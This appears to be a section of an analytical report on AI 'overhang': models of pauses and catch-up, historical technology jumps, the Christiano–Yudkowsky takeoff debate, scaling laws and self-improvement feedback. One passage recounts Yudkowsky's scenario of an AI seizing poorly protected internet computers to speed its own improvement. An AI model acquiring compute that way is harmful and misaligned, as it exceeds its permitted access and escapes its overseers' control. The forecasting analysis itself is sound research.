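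The value of *T* depends largely on how the restraint ends. A limit might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a breakthrough abroad. Developers could then use everything they had in reserve as fast as they were able. A government could instead raise the limit gradually, which would spread the release over several years. Stein-Perlman thought some measures, such as those that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas, would not create an overhang.

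*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two rival countries whose stocks of chips keep growing during it. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to advance from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Installed compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, and quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. A country can therefore do research twice as fast after a one-year pause as it could at the start, and four times as fast after a two-year pause.

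| Length of the pause | Time for the lagging country to reach the leader's frozen level | Time to make the 18-month advance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 11.2 months |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 6.5 months |

In the middle column, the gap is between two countries rather than between potential and use. The lagging country starts six months behind. Each month it closes about 11% of the remaining gap by copying, as in the model above with a *T* of about nine months, and it also does its own research. Copying slows as the gap narrows, so the country needs 12 months to make up the six-month lag. A longer pause leaves the rate of copying unchanged but speeds up the country's own research.

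The last column is closer to an overhang. Gan calculates these times for a country that secretly breaks the agreement, but they should also apply to one that resumes openly when the agreement ends. After a two-year pause, the country would complete the advance 30.5 months after the pause began, instead of 18. The delay is 12.5 months, so it would have recovered almost half of the lost time. This is only a partial catch-up to the old line, but the country would also make 18 months of progress in six and a half.

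Gan's numbers are inputs for a scenario, not estimates, and the result depends on compute growing as fast during the pause as before it. If compute also stopped growing, the advance would still take 18 months after the pause, and the country would recover none of the lost time.

### Jumps in past technologies

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers at AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, to help judge how likely one is in AI. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as the number of years the new progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers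 counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large.

They started from about 90 suggestions, collected through sources including social media, a bounty and searches for abrupt graphs, and kept the cases for which they could find data. They excluded measures that somebody could invent just to contain a jump, such as one shop's weekly deliveries of seltzer to a single street. Because they were looking for jumps, their cases contain far more jumps than a random sample would.

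*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 38 trends. Ten events caused a large jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend.

| Event | Record that jumped | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures, from 13 to 62.5 metres | Unclear, but four taller pyramids soon followed |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size, about five times the weight of any earlier ship | One engineer's ambition |
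| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message, previously over a week | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | A lasting cable, after years without enough support |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object, from about 1 mile to 25 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from far away |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing, about four times that of the fastest liners | Aircraft had gained enough range |
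| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | A valuable site and a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Strength relative to TNT, from about 2 to 4,500 | New physics, huge spending and a critical mass |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | An unpowered flight of that length has to be very fast |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction, from about 30 to over 90 kelvin | A new class of materials |

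Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes became faster over the next 16 years, but this did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one also had the range to fly about 1,600 miles without landing.

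Unused potential may explain some of the other jumps too. Grace suggests that engineers could have built something like the Paris Gun earlier but had no reason to. She also notes that by the time scientists understood that nuclear weapons were possible, a very large project to build them was already worthwhile. Neither case fits the definition of overhang exactly, because both still required a great deal of new engineering.

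Five more events caused clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 departed from their trends, but those trends were too irregular for the departures to mean much. About a third of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. The average chance of one in a given year was about 0.1%, but such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. Because of how AI Impacts chose its cases, these figures are better read as upper limits than as estimates for technology in general.

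Neither of the two AI measures in the survey had a substantial jump. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, a jump is some evidence that more fast progress will follow. In the closing-gap model, by contrast, the pace returns to normal once developers have used up the reserve.

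The choice of baseline also affects the size of jumps in real records. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing along an accelerating curve, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in land speed records when it treated them as one linear trend, but it found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when it divided them into several trends.

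The survey cannot show how often overhangs lead to a catch-up, because its measure leaves catch-ups out. If a record does not improve for a hundred years and then makes all the progress expected over that time at once, the measured discontinuity is zero.

### The search for overhangs in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger looked for such cases in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. To count, a case needed a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth back to the original trend, driven by inputs that had kept improving during the pause. He looked through several hundred graphs, from the AI Impacts survey and a database of 135 technologies, and summed up his answer as "No".

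The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as the Second World War approached and, apart from a new record in 1947, barely resumed until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once somebody put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend line, so the catch-up was partial. Few people spend much on breaking the record, and Heninger thinks somebody might have used a jet engine sooner if the technology had been more important.

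The graph for optical cables best matched the pattern of an overhang, with a pause followed by a return to the old trend. But the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, whereas the fourth needed three that worked only together. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress as engineers exhausted one design and moved to the next. Heninger set both cases aside because he was interested in government-imposed pauses. They seem more relevant to algorithmic overhang in general, since AI could also stall until researchers find the last of several methods that work only in combination.

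Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, had an outside cause and a clear end. Manufacturing improved during those years, so producers might have been able to make alcohol much more cheaply afterwards. Heninger could not find comparable cost data to check this. People drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price, but consumption is a poor measure of production costs.

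He also discussed nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules made new reactors far more expensive. Supporters of nuclear power hope looser rules would cut costs about tenfold, back to their 1960s level. He says a return to the old trend would require a millionfold cut, which nobody expects. The comparison is a little unfair, because he fitted that trend to only four years of data, and the cost of steel and concrete would stop prices from falling nearly that far.

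Heninger gives three possible reasons why catch-ups are rare. First, governments seldom lift a restriction completely. After scientists ended their temporary ban on recombinant DNA experiments in 1975, they still followed stricter rules than before. Second, a ban drives away investors and researchers, and researchers especially may be slow to return. Third, a ban reduces demand for a technology's inputs. A pause in record attempts by jet-powered cars did not affect engine makers, because the cars used so few engines. But AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips, which is a good reason to doubt Gan's assumption that compute would grow just as fast during a pause.

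#### Objections from readers

A reader of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* proposed the naval treaty of 1922 as an example. It limited the building of warships until the mid-1930s, while aircraft kept improving. By the reader's count, which gives small carriers less weight, the American carrier fleet then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found something like an overhang in the total tonnage of the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. A writer on naval history then persuaded him that the data were unreliable, with some figures off by a factor of ten. The case is also weak because countries build warships when they are at war, whether or not construction was limited before.

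The same reader made the more useful point that an overhang does not require a full catch-up. In the reader's example, AI changes unusually fast in the year after a five-year pause but is still less advanced in 2040 than it would have been without the pause. Heninger's search for a return to the old trend could miss such cases.

Other readers thought his examples supported the opposite conclusion. One asked why he had answered "No" when he had found the land speed record. Another saw a clear overhang of designs in nuclear power, since engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. This reader expected that under looser rules, growth would be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, then speed up. In the closing-gap model, that would mean a large *G₀* and a long *T*.

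Heninger's evidence is limited, even though he draws on several hundred graphs. Testing his question requires a technology whose development was stopped by an outside event and later allowed to resume, and he names very few. The only one with usable data showed a partial catch-up. His results are a good reason not to assume that a full catch-up would follow a pause in AI, but a weak basis for estimating how likely one is. He accepts that an overhang is plausible, but thinks AI would more probably resume at a similar or slower pace than before.

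### The record around the first reasoning models

The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is the most recent candidate for a jump in AI. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose only from 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to 130.0 by June 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, a rise of 12.7 points in six months. The best score has since risen by about 15 points a year.

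In the 15 months before June 2024, the best score rose by 3.4 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that growth after April 2024 was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier trend of roughly 8 points a year.

| Baseline | Points a year | The rise of 12.7 points, in years of earlier progress | Discontinuity, after subtracting six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 years |
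| Longer trend before April 2024 | About 8 | 1.6 | 1.1 years |

Even the larger figure is well below the ten years that AI Impacts required. It also depends on a trend of only two points, the minimum AI Impacts accepted. Much of the rise looks like a catch-up after a slow period. If scores had kept rising from GPT-4's at the old rate of 8 points a year, they would have reached almost 140 by December 2024, so o1 was only about five months ahead of that trend. At the later rate of 15 points a year, the whole rise equals about ten months of progress, though nobody could have used that baseline at the time.

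The index records only scores, so attributing the rise to an overhang is an interpretation. It is plausible, because developers used the new methods to get more out of chips and base models they already had. But they were also spending more on compute, and the index may give a lot of weight to the mathematics and programming problems on which reasoning helps most.

In the almost two years since o1, progress has stayed about 7 points a year faster than the old rate of about 8. If developers had used up a fixed reserve within a few months, progress should have slowed to the old rate again. A slower release could have sustained the pace, but for the extra 7 points a year to have faded by no more than a fifth in that time, *T* would have to be nearly eight years and the original gap about 55 points, or seven years of progress at the old rate. A lasting change in the growth rate, like those Grace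 often found alongside jumps, seems a simpler explanation.

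## The argument that an overhang causes a sudden jump, premise by premise

Past technologies show that sudden jumps happen, but not that unused potential usually causes them. Anyone who expects an overhang to cause one in AI therefore needs an argument about what would happen on its release. People rarely write out every step, but the argument has six premises:

1. The unused stock of chips, methods, data or abilities is large.
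2. One missing element has kept people from using the stock, and this element arrives whole.
3. People can then use the stock quickly.
4. Capability rises steeply as they use it.
5. Nobody has already taken the easy gains.
6. The first gains speed up further ones.

A jump requires every premise except the last, faster research, which only makes a jump larger. But if AI systems were already close to improving themselves without help, faster research could turn even a modest release into a large one.

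In the earlier example, releasing a thousandfold reserve within a month puts developers almost three years ahead of a trend of tenfold growth a year. If cruder methods have already used up a factor of 100, the jump shrinks to 11 months. If the remaining factor of ten takes six months to use, the jump is only half a year. And if ten times the effective compute makes little difference to what the system can do, hardly anyone will notice the jump.

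If five independent premises each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 17%. In practice, some of the premises tend to be true together. For example, an entirely new approach to AI would probably supply a missing element and leave many easy gains untaken.

### How large the stock is and how quickly people can use it

The size of the hardware stock depends on whether busy chips count. As GreaterWrong points out, a chess program can fill a very large computer by searching further ahead, though this is probably not the best use of the machine. AI developers had few idle chips in 2026, so the stock is large only if a better method could do much more with chips that are already running. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, and past gains in chess or production planning are weak evidence of how many gains remain.

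How quickly people can use a new method depends on what they have to change. Users can copy a better prompt the same day, while a new type of network needs tests and then a training run of weeks or months. But a delay matters less if the overhang is large. A three-month training run reduces the jump by three months of progress, which would cancel an overhang worth three months but make little difference to one worth five years.

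### Whether the missing element arrives whole

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that AI would transform the world gradually before anyone built a superintelligent system. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute that followed, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth.

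Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. Yudkowsky answered the essay in September 2021, and the two then debated it in a text chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He objected that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have much less than 95% of the final system's ability. He pointed out that physicists in Chicago had a pile that was almost good enough an hour before they achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, but that earlier nuclear systems had produced little net power. He also said that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

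These examples show that an almost complete invention can be almost useless, but not how often this happens. Computers, ships and chess programs mostly improved gradually, so each side can keep finding comparisons that support its view. Even Grace's survey, which deliberately looked for jumps, found large, clear ones in only about a third of its trends.

Christiano agreed that a single AI project may fail until somebody tells its programmers about a technique they had missed. But he did not expect this at the frontier, because the leading projects have already picked the "low hanging fruit".

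Yudkowsky's clearest scenario combines a missing element with hardware that is already available. In it, researchers have built the parts of a mind that chimpanzees also have, such as perception and memory. Someone adds the ability to reflect, and the system becomes about as general as a human. The developers then give it 100 times as many chips, whereas people cannot expand a brain this way. The system can now think some thoughts 10,000 times faster and has more brainpower than its designers used to create it.

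The comparison with chimpanzees is central to his case. Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago, while complex animals have existed for roughly 500 million years. The time since the separation is about the same fraction of that history as one year is of the history of AI since 1955. Christiano replied that natural selection had not favoured skill at science or technology in chimpanzees, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those skills may have remained available.

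*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this as an overhang and compares it to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Once the company hires salespeople, its sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Few companies would make that mistake, and AI developers are likewise unlikely to overlook a simple change that makes their product ten times better.

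Yudkowsky answered that a fairly small number of genetic changes had still made a chimpanzee-like brain far more general, whatever the reason for those changes. AI researchers could therefore come across a similar change. This is a good reason to think a missing element is possible, but weaker evidence that it would be found all at once, because researchers are looking for general ability and would probably notice partial successes.

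#### Methods that change how cost grows

A reader of Christiano's essay suggested another way for an element to arrive all at once. Researchers may be solving some crucial problem with a method that needs much more computation than necessary as the problem grows. For example, sorting *n* names by comparing every pair takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, while a good method takes about *n* log₂ *n*. The good method needs about one-seventh as many comparisons for 100 names, and about 1/25,000 as many for a million. If people discovered such a method only after they had built very fast computers, they could suddenly solve far larger problems.

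Christiano asked for examples and said even one example with significant economic impact would move him a little towards expecting a fast takeoff. The reader could offer only an unpublished result in a niche area, and guessed that such improvements happen at most once or twice for any problem many people care about. The 43,000-fold gain in production planning was larger than the gain in the sorting example, but it took 15 years.

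#### A new approach that needs little hardware

Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that there is still an important discovery to make. He expects AGI to come from a new approach that learns more like the brain and needs little hardware. If he is right, the world may already have enough chips to run a huge number of these systems when the first one works. Investment in language models would not necessarily have reduced this overhang, because a larger language model is not an early version of the new system.

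More efficient ways to learn exist, since people learn to reason from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model. But this doesn't show that researchers will find the whole method at once. The Transformer took little compute to invent, yet developers spent about three years building larger versions before they had GPT-3. A brain-like approach might go through a similar period of weak but promising prototypes. It could still produce a jump if that period were short or if few people noticed the prototypes.

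### Whether weaker versions use up the stock first

Christiano expected investors to fund most of the easy gains long before AI could transform the world. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was unusually far ahead of other Go programs because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had built the best programs. Even so, he estimated the jump at only a few years of progress. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he predicted that companies would eventually invest trillions of dollars in AI, leaving few areas as neglected as Go had been. He added that a rise in research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year would bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view.

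Yudkowsky said that a world with trillions of dollars in AI investment and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending on AI chips and data centres is now approaching $1 trillion a year, although revenue is well short of that. Programming tools have also improved through several generations, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, much as Christiano expected. This evidence favours Christiano on how much people would spend before the most powerful systems arrived. It is weaker evidence on whether a discovery outside the methods being funded could cause a sudden jump.

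Lukas Finnveden made a related argument in his 2023 post *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. A developer that can afford to train an expensive model can also afford to run many copies of it, and this will be true before the models outperform human experts. He therefore expected AI to change the world first through a large amount of mediocre or specialised thinking, and broadly superior systems to follow soon after.

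But running a mediocre model doesn't use up a chip, so if a much better model appears, the owner can load it onto the same chips. Suppose a company replaces 10,000 mediocre AI workers with 10,000 excellent ones. This is a smaller change than going from none to 10,000 excellent ones, but it could happen much faster, because the company already has the data centres, the customers and some experience of managing AI workers. Weaker versions therefore make the jump smaller but more sudden.

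Easy gains can also remain available because people choose not to take them. Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse or are unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day become willing. A company might cause this by banning a capable model from its own research for several years and then suddenly lifting the ban. This would create a deployment overhang inside the laboratory that customers and competitors might not see. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance overall.

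### Whether capability rises steeply

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics test, rose steeply. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model at launch would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

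Over almost the same period, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 to 167. That is about 16 points a year, close to its usual pace.

A steady rise in ability can produce a leap like this because many test scores follow an S-shaped curve. If most of the problems are about equally hard, a model that has just started to solve a few of them will soon solve many. The table shows an S-curve drawn through the two FrontierMath scores. The three middle values are illustrations, not test results.

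| Capabilities Index | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 150 | 5% |
| 154 | 20% |
| 158 | 55% |
| 162 | 85% |
| 167 | 98% |

The second four-point rise in the index adds more than twice as many percentage points to the test score as the first, although the underlying ability grew equally both times. Someone who looks only at the test could mistake steady progress for the release of an overhang.

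Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about which kind of measure matters. One commenter on their dispute pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well language models predict text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have known in advance how well a model would have to predict text to be useful. Yudkowsky likewise expected sudden changes in what AI could do even though the underlying trends were smooth. Christiano answered that he was willing to predict gradual progress in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or scores on any benchmark already in use.

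The FrontierMath results seem to support Yudkowsky's view about individual tests, while the index supports Christiano's view about the average of many. Still, several models could have contributed to the rise over those fourteen months. The contrast can be sharper on long tasks, because raising the success rate on each of 20 steps from 90% to 99% raises the success rate on the whole task from 12% to 82%.

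#### Diminishing returns to compute

The same increase in compute brings less improvement as models grow. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this scaling law for the best model that a given amount of training compute can produce:

*L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)*

Here *L* is the error in predicting text and *C* is compute in FLOP. Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the part of the error above 1.7. From 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, that part falls from 0.85 to 0.42. From 10^26 to 10^28, it falls only from 0.10 to 0.05. Releasing a hundredfold reserve would therefore have removed more than eight times as much error at the smaller scale as at the larger one.

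"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares the best models with a "meek" model, whose developer never spends more than $1,000 on training. Both developers benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year, but the leading developer also increases its spending 3.57-fold each year. By the paper's formula, the gap between the two models' errors grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the gap in spending keeps growing. If this is right, a developer that suddenly put a large stock of extra chips into training might gain only a small lead.

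Gundlach and colleagues get a similar result when they convert error into scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The leading model first pulls far ahead, and the cheap one later catches up. The lead lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row. On a harder version of the test, they found that models within a fixed price range had been catching up with the best ones, but comparisons between models of fixed size were inconclusive.

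Their model assumes that everyone learns from the same distribution of human text. They are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach an AI system skills that are not in that text. This matters because much of the progress of reasoning models in mathematics probably came from such training.

Extra compute for standard training will therefore probably bring a modest gain overall, with large jumps on the few tests where models are near the steep part of the curve. A new learning method could bring larger gains because it would change the scaling law.

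### Whether the first gains speed up further ones

In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky described how a sudden increase in hardware could start runaway improvement. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would take fifty years to make just the improvements it had in mind. The AI then took over poorly protected computers on the internet, or legally rented more. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make improvement only ten times faster, which would still cut the fifty years to five.

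If speed is proportional to computing power raised to some exponent, his guess implies an exponent of ¼, so sixteen times the computing power would double the speed. Yudkowsky did not expect such a gain for every program. He said he would not fear Cyc, an AI project built on hand-written facts and rules, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

More hardware would also make later improvements more valuable, because each would apply to 10,000 times as much computing power. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which either escape the pile or can split other atoms. A smaller share escapes from a larger pile, so adding uranium can make the reaction self-sustaining even though each atom behaves as before.

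The comparison depends on *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If *k* is below 1, one initial improvement leads to a total of

*1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)*

At 0.6 the total is 2.5, and at 0.999 it is 1,000. At 1 or above, the total grows without limit. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky used the difference between 0.999 and 1.001 to argue that a small change in design can have an enormous effect.

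But the effect may take a long time to appear. If *k* is 1.001, each round of improvement brings only 0.1% more than the one before, so the gain per round takes about 693 rounds to double. Neutrons complete a round in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas AI developers may need days or months to make and test an improvement. If a round takes a week, the doubling takes about 13 years. An overhang would have to raise *k* well above 1, or make the rounds much shorter, to cause a sudden jump in this way.

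*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* questions the comparison to a nuclear chain reaction, because nothing in AI corresponds to the lost neutrons. Any system that can keep improving itself has in some sense passed the threshold. Its speed depends on whether its ability to make discoveries grows faster than their difficulty. A reader of the 2008 essay similarly objected that in Yudkowsky's equation for compound growth, *dy/dt = m × y*, the growth rate *m* can have any value, and no particular value separates slow growth from fast.

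Christiano expected AI to speed up research gradually, because an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that is great at it. AI might first double the pace of research, then double it again after six months and again after another three. Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre stage might last only a month. Programmers have now used AI tools for years, so that stage has already lasted longer than a month, but those tools may be a poor guide to systems that can do all the research themselves.

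Christiano's own version would still be extremely fast. If successive doublings took 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, all of them would fit into two years. Runaway progress could therefore happen without any overhang.

The most recent evidence is a September 2026 estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that each index point currently makes research 9% more productive, below the 15% needed for self-sustaining progress. If these gains compound, an overhang that raised the index by ten points would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times at the 15% threshold.

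On these figures, releasing an overhang today would speed up later research, but the acceleration would fade unless developers also added chips, data or people. But if the feedback keeps growing stronger, the same release could have much larger effects in a few years.

### How the six varieties compare

The ratings in the table are judgments of how well each premise holds for each variety in 2026, based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

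| Variety | Large stock | One missing element | Quick to use | Steep gain | Easy gains left | Speeds up research | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Most chips are busy. Owners can reassign them quickly, but larger training runs take months and bring diminishing returns. More chips allow more experiments. |
| Algorithmic | Unknown | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | High | Nobody knows what remains to be found. Most methods bring small gains, but a new approach could change the scaling law and make AI researchers more capable. It would probably need a training run. |
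| Inference | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | One problem can receive far more compute, but all problems together cannot. Users need only money and free chips, though returns diminish. Extra copies can help with research. |
| Data | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Much video and private text is unused, but some has little value. Developers need permission or better methods, then time to clean the data and train on them. |
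| Elicitation | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | One prompt or harness can bring a large gain within days, but often only on some tasks. Developers already use many standard techniques. Better research agents would speed up further work. |
| Deployment | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Many firms use little AI. A release or new feature can remove a shared obstacle, but human review and slow reorganisation limit the gains. Research speeds up if laboratories had held back their own use. |

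A jump is most likely when an algorithmic overhang is combined with a large inference overhang. The new method would supply the missing element, and chips already running weaker models could switch to the new model as soon as it was ready. Copies of that model could then help improve the method further. The jump would be largest if the method needed little training, as in Byrnes's scenario, because developers would not have to wait months for the first capable model. The weakest assumption is that such a method will arrive complete instead of being developed in steps.

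A hardware or data overhang on its own is more likely to bring a catch-up than a sudden jump, because developers need time to train on the new chips or data and each addition tends to help less than the last. Extra inference compute usually brings a limited gain that ends when the spare chips run out. An elicitation overhang can cause a sudden jump on one test, but it would have to improve many abilities at once to move the general index far above its trend.

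A deployment overhang usually closes gradually, as use catches up with capability. The main exception is when a developer releases a powerful model it had withheld, which could look like a large jump to the public.
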